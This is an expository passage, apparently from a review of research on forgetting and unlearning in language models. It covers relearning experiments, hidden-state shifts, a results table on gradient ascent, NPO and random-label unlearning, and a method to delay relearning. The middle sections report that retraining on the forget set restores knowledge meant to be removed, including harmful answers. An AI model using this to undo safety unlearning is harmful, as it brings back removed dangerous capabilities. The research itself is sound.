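A model that can no longer answer a question may still hold the answer in its weights. French describes early tests of this by Hetherington and Seidenberg, who measured how long a network took to relearn what it had lost. Networks that seemed to have forgotten everything often relearned it very quickly, but later work found exceptions.

The language model whose accuracy fell to around 10% had lost very little of what it had learned. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* reports that after a recovery stage the model again answered nearly 100% of the old questions correctly, and 96% when recovery began only at the end of the second task.

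Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that a model can partly recover forgotten facts without being trained on them again. They trained a small model on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B, with each group's home towns and other details drawn from its own list. Then they trained it only on new people, whose details came from B's list. Recall of the facts about group A collapsed early, partly returned as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined.

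They trace the collapse to a shift that all the old facts share. The model represents questions about home towns similarly, so training it to answer with towns from B's list moves the hidden states for all of these questions in the same direction. The model then ranks towns from B's list above those from A's, even though the differences that encode who lives where are nearly intact.

Normalisation explains the recovery. It rescales each hidden state to a fixed length, so a large common shift makes the part specific to each person small. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the shift interferes with the correct answers, and further training shrinks it. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared change from the logits, the collapse disappeared and only the slow erosion remained.

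They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained model, on new facts. Removing a single direction from each weight matrix's update brought back most of the lost old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Further training alone restored the old facts only when the new facts were arbitrary. When the new facts were about real products, whose names hint at the manufacturer, the shift along that direction remained useful and the old facts did not return.

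These experiments did not use gradient ascent. Gradient ascent on many answers at once probably produces a shared shift too, but it never reaches a point where the new answers are right, so by this account nothing would reverse the shift.

Xu and colleagues tested recovery after ascent by taking the models that had gone through 100 requests and briefly retraining them on the forget set. The cells show accuracy on the retained text before and after that retraining. The original accuracy was 65.5%. "Random labels" means ordinary descent towards randomly chosen answers.

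| Training | Learning rate 0.000003 | Learning rate 0.000005 | Learning rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 14.4%, 65.2% | 6.2%, 65.0% | 0.0%, 1.8% |
| NPO | 64.1%, 65.5% | 52.3%, 65.5% | 37.9%, 45.6% |
| Random labels | 0.7%, 65.3% | 0.4%, 65.3% | 0.0%, 2.8% |

At the two lower rates, the model recovered almost all of the lost ability even though the retraining used none of the retained text, so it must still have had that ability. At the highest rate, the models trained with gradient ascent or random labels recovered almost nothing, and the model trained with NPO recovered just over a quarter of what it had lost. Training on random labels used no negative updates but gave the same pattern as gradient ascent, so permanent loss seems to depend more on how far training moves the model than on the sign of the loss.

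The two outcomes can be distinguished by the model's hidden states but not by accuracy alone, since 6.2% and 0.0% both look like total failure. Xu and colleagues measured how far the average hidden state for retained text had moved along the two directions in which the original model's states varied most. Before any retraining, the distance was about 9 at the middle rate and 121 at the highest.

Repairing the model by retraining on the forget set also brings back what it was supposed to forget. At the middle rate, accuracy on the forgotten text rose from 9.1% to 80.0%, slightly above its original level. Harmless data worked much less well in a separate test, in which Xu and colleagues combined ascent and retain training but changed only the most influential weights. Retraining on retained text then recovered 2.4 of the 9.6 points lost on such text. In a second run, unrelated text recovered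 2.1 of 14.1 points. The damage in these runs was milder and the method was different, so they do not show whether harmless data could repair a collapsed model.

The dot-product rule suggests why the forget set is so effective. Gradient descent on it roughly reverses the weight changes made by gradient ascent, which restores all the predictions that depended on that direction, including those the ascent was meant to remove. Similarly, when Ko and colleagues fine-tuned a model to fill its knowledge holes, some of the harmful answers returned.

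Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, try to make forgotten data slow to relearn. They retrain the unlearned model on the forget set, measure the gap at each step between its error and the lowest error it can reach, and add up the gaps. A low total means much of the data's influence remained. To raise the total, they combine gradient ascent and training on the retain set with shrinking the weights and adding random noise to them. The noise affects every weight, so training on the retain set has to preserve everything else the model has learned.
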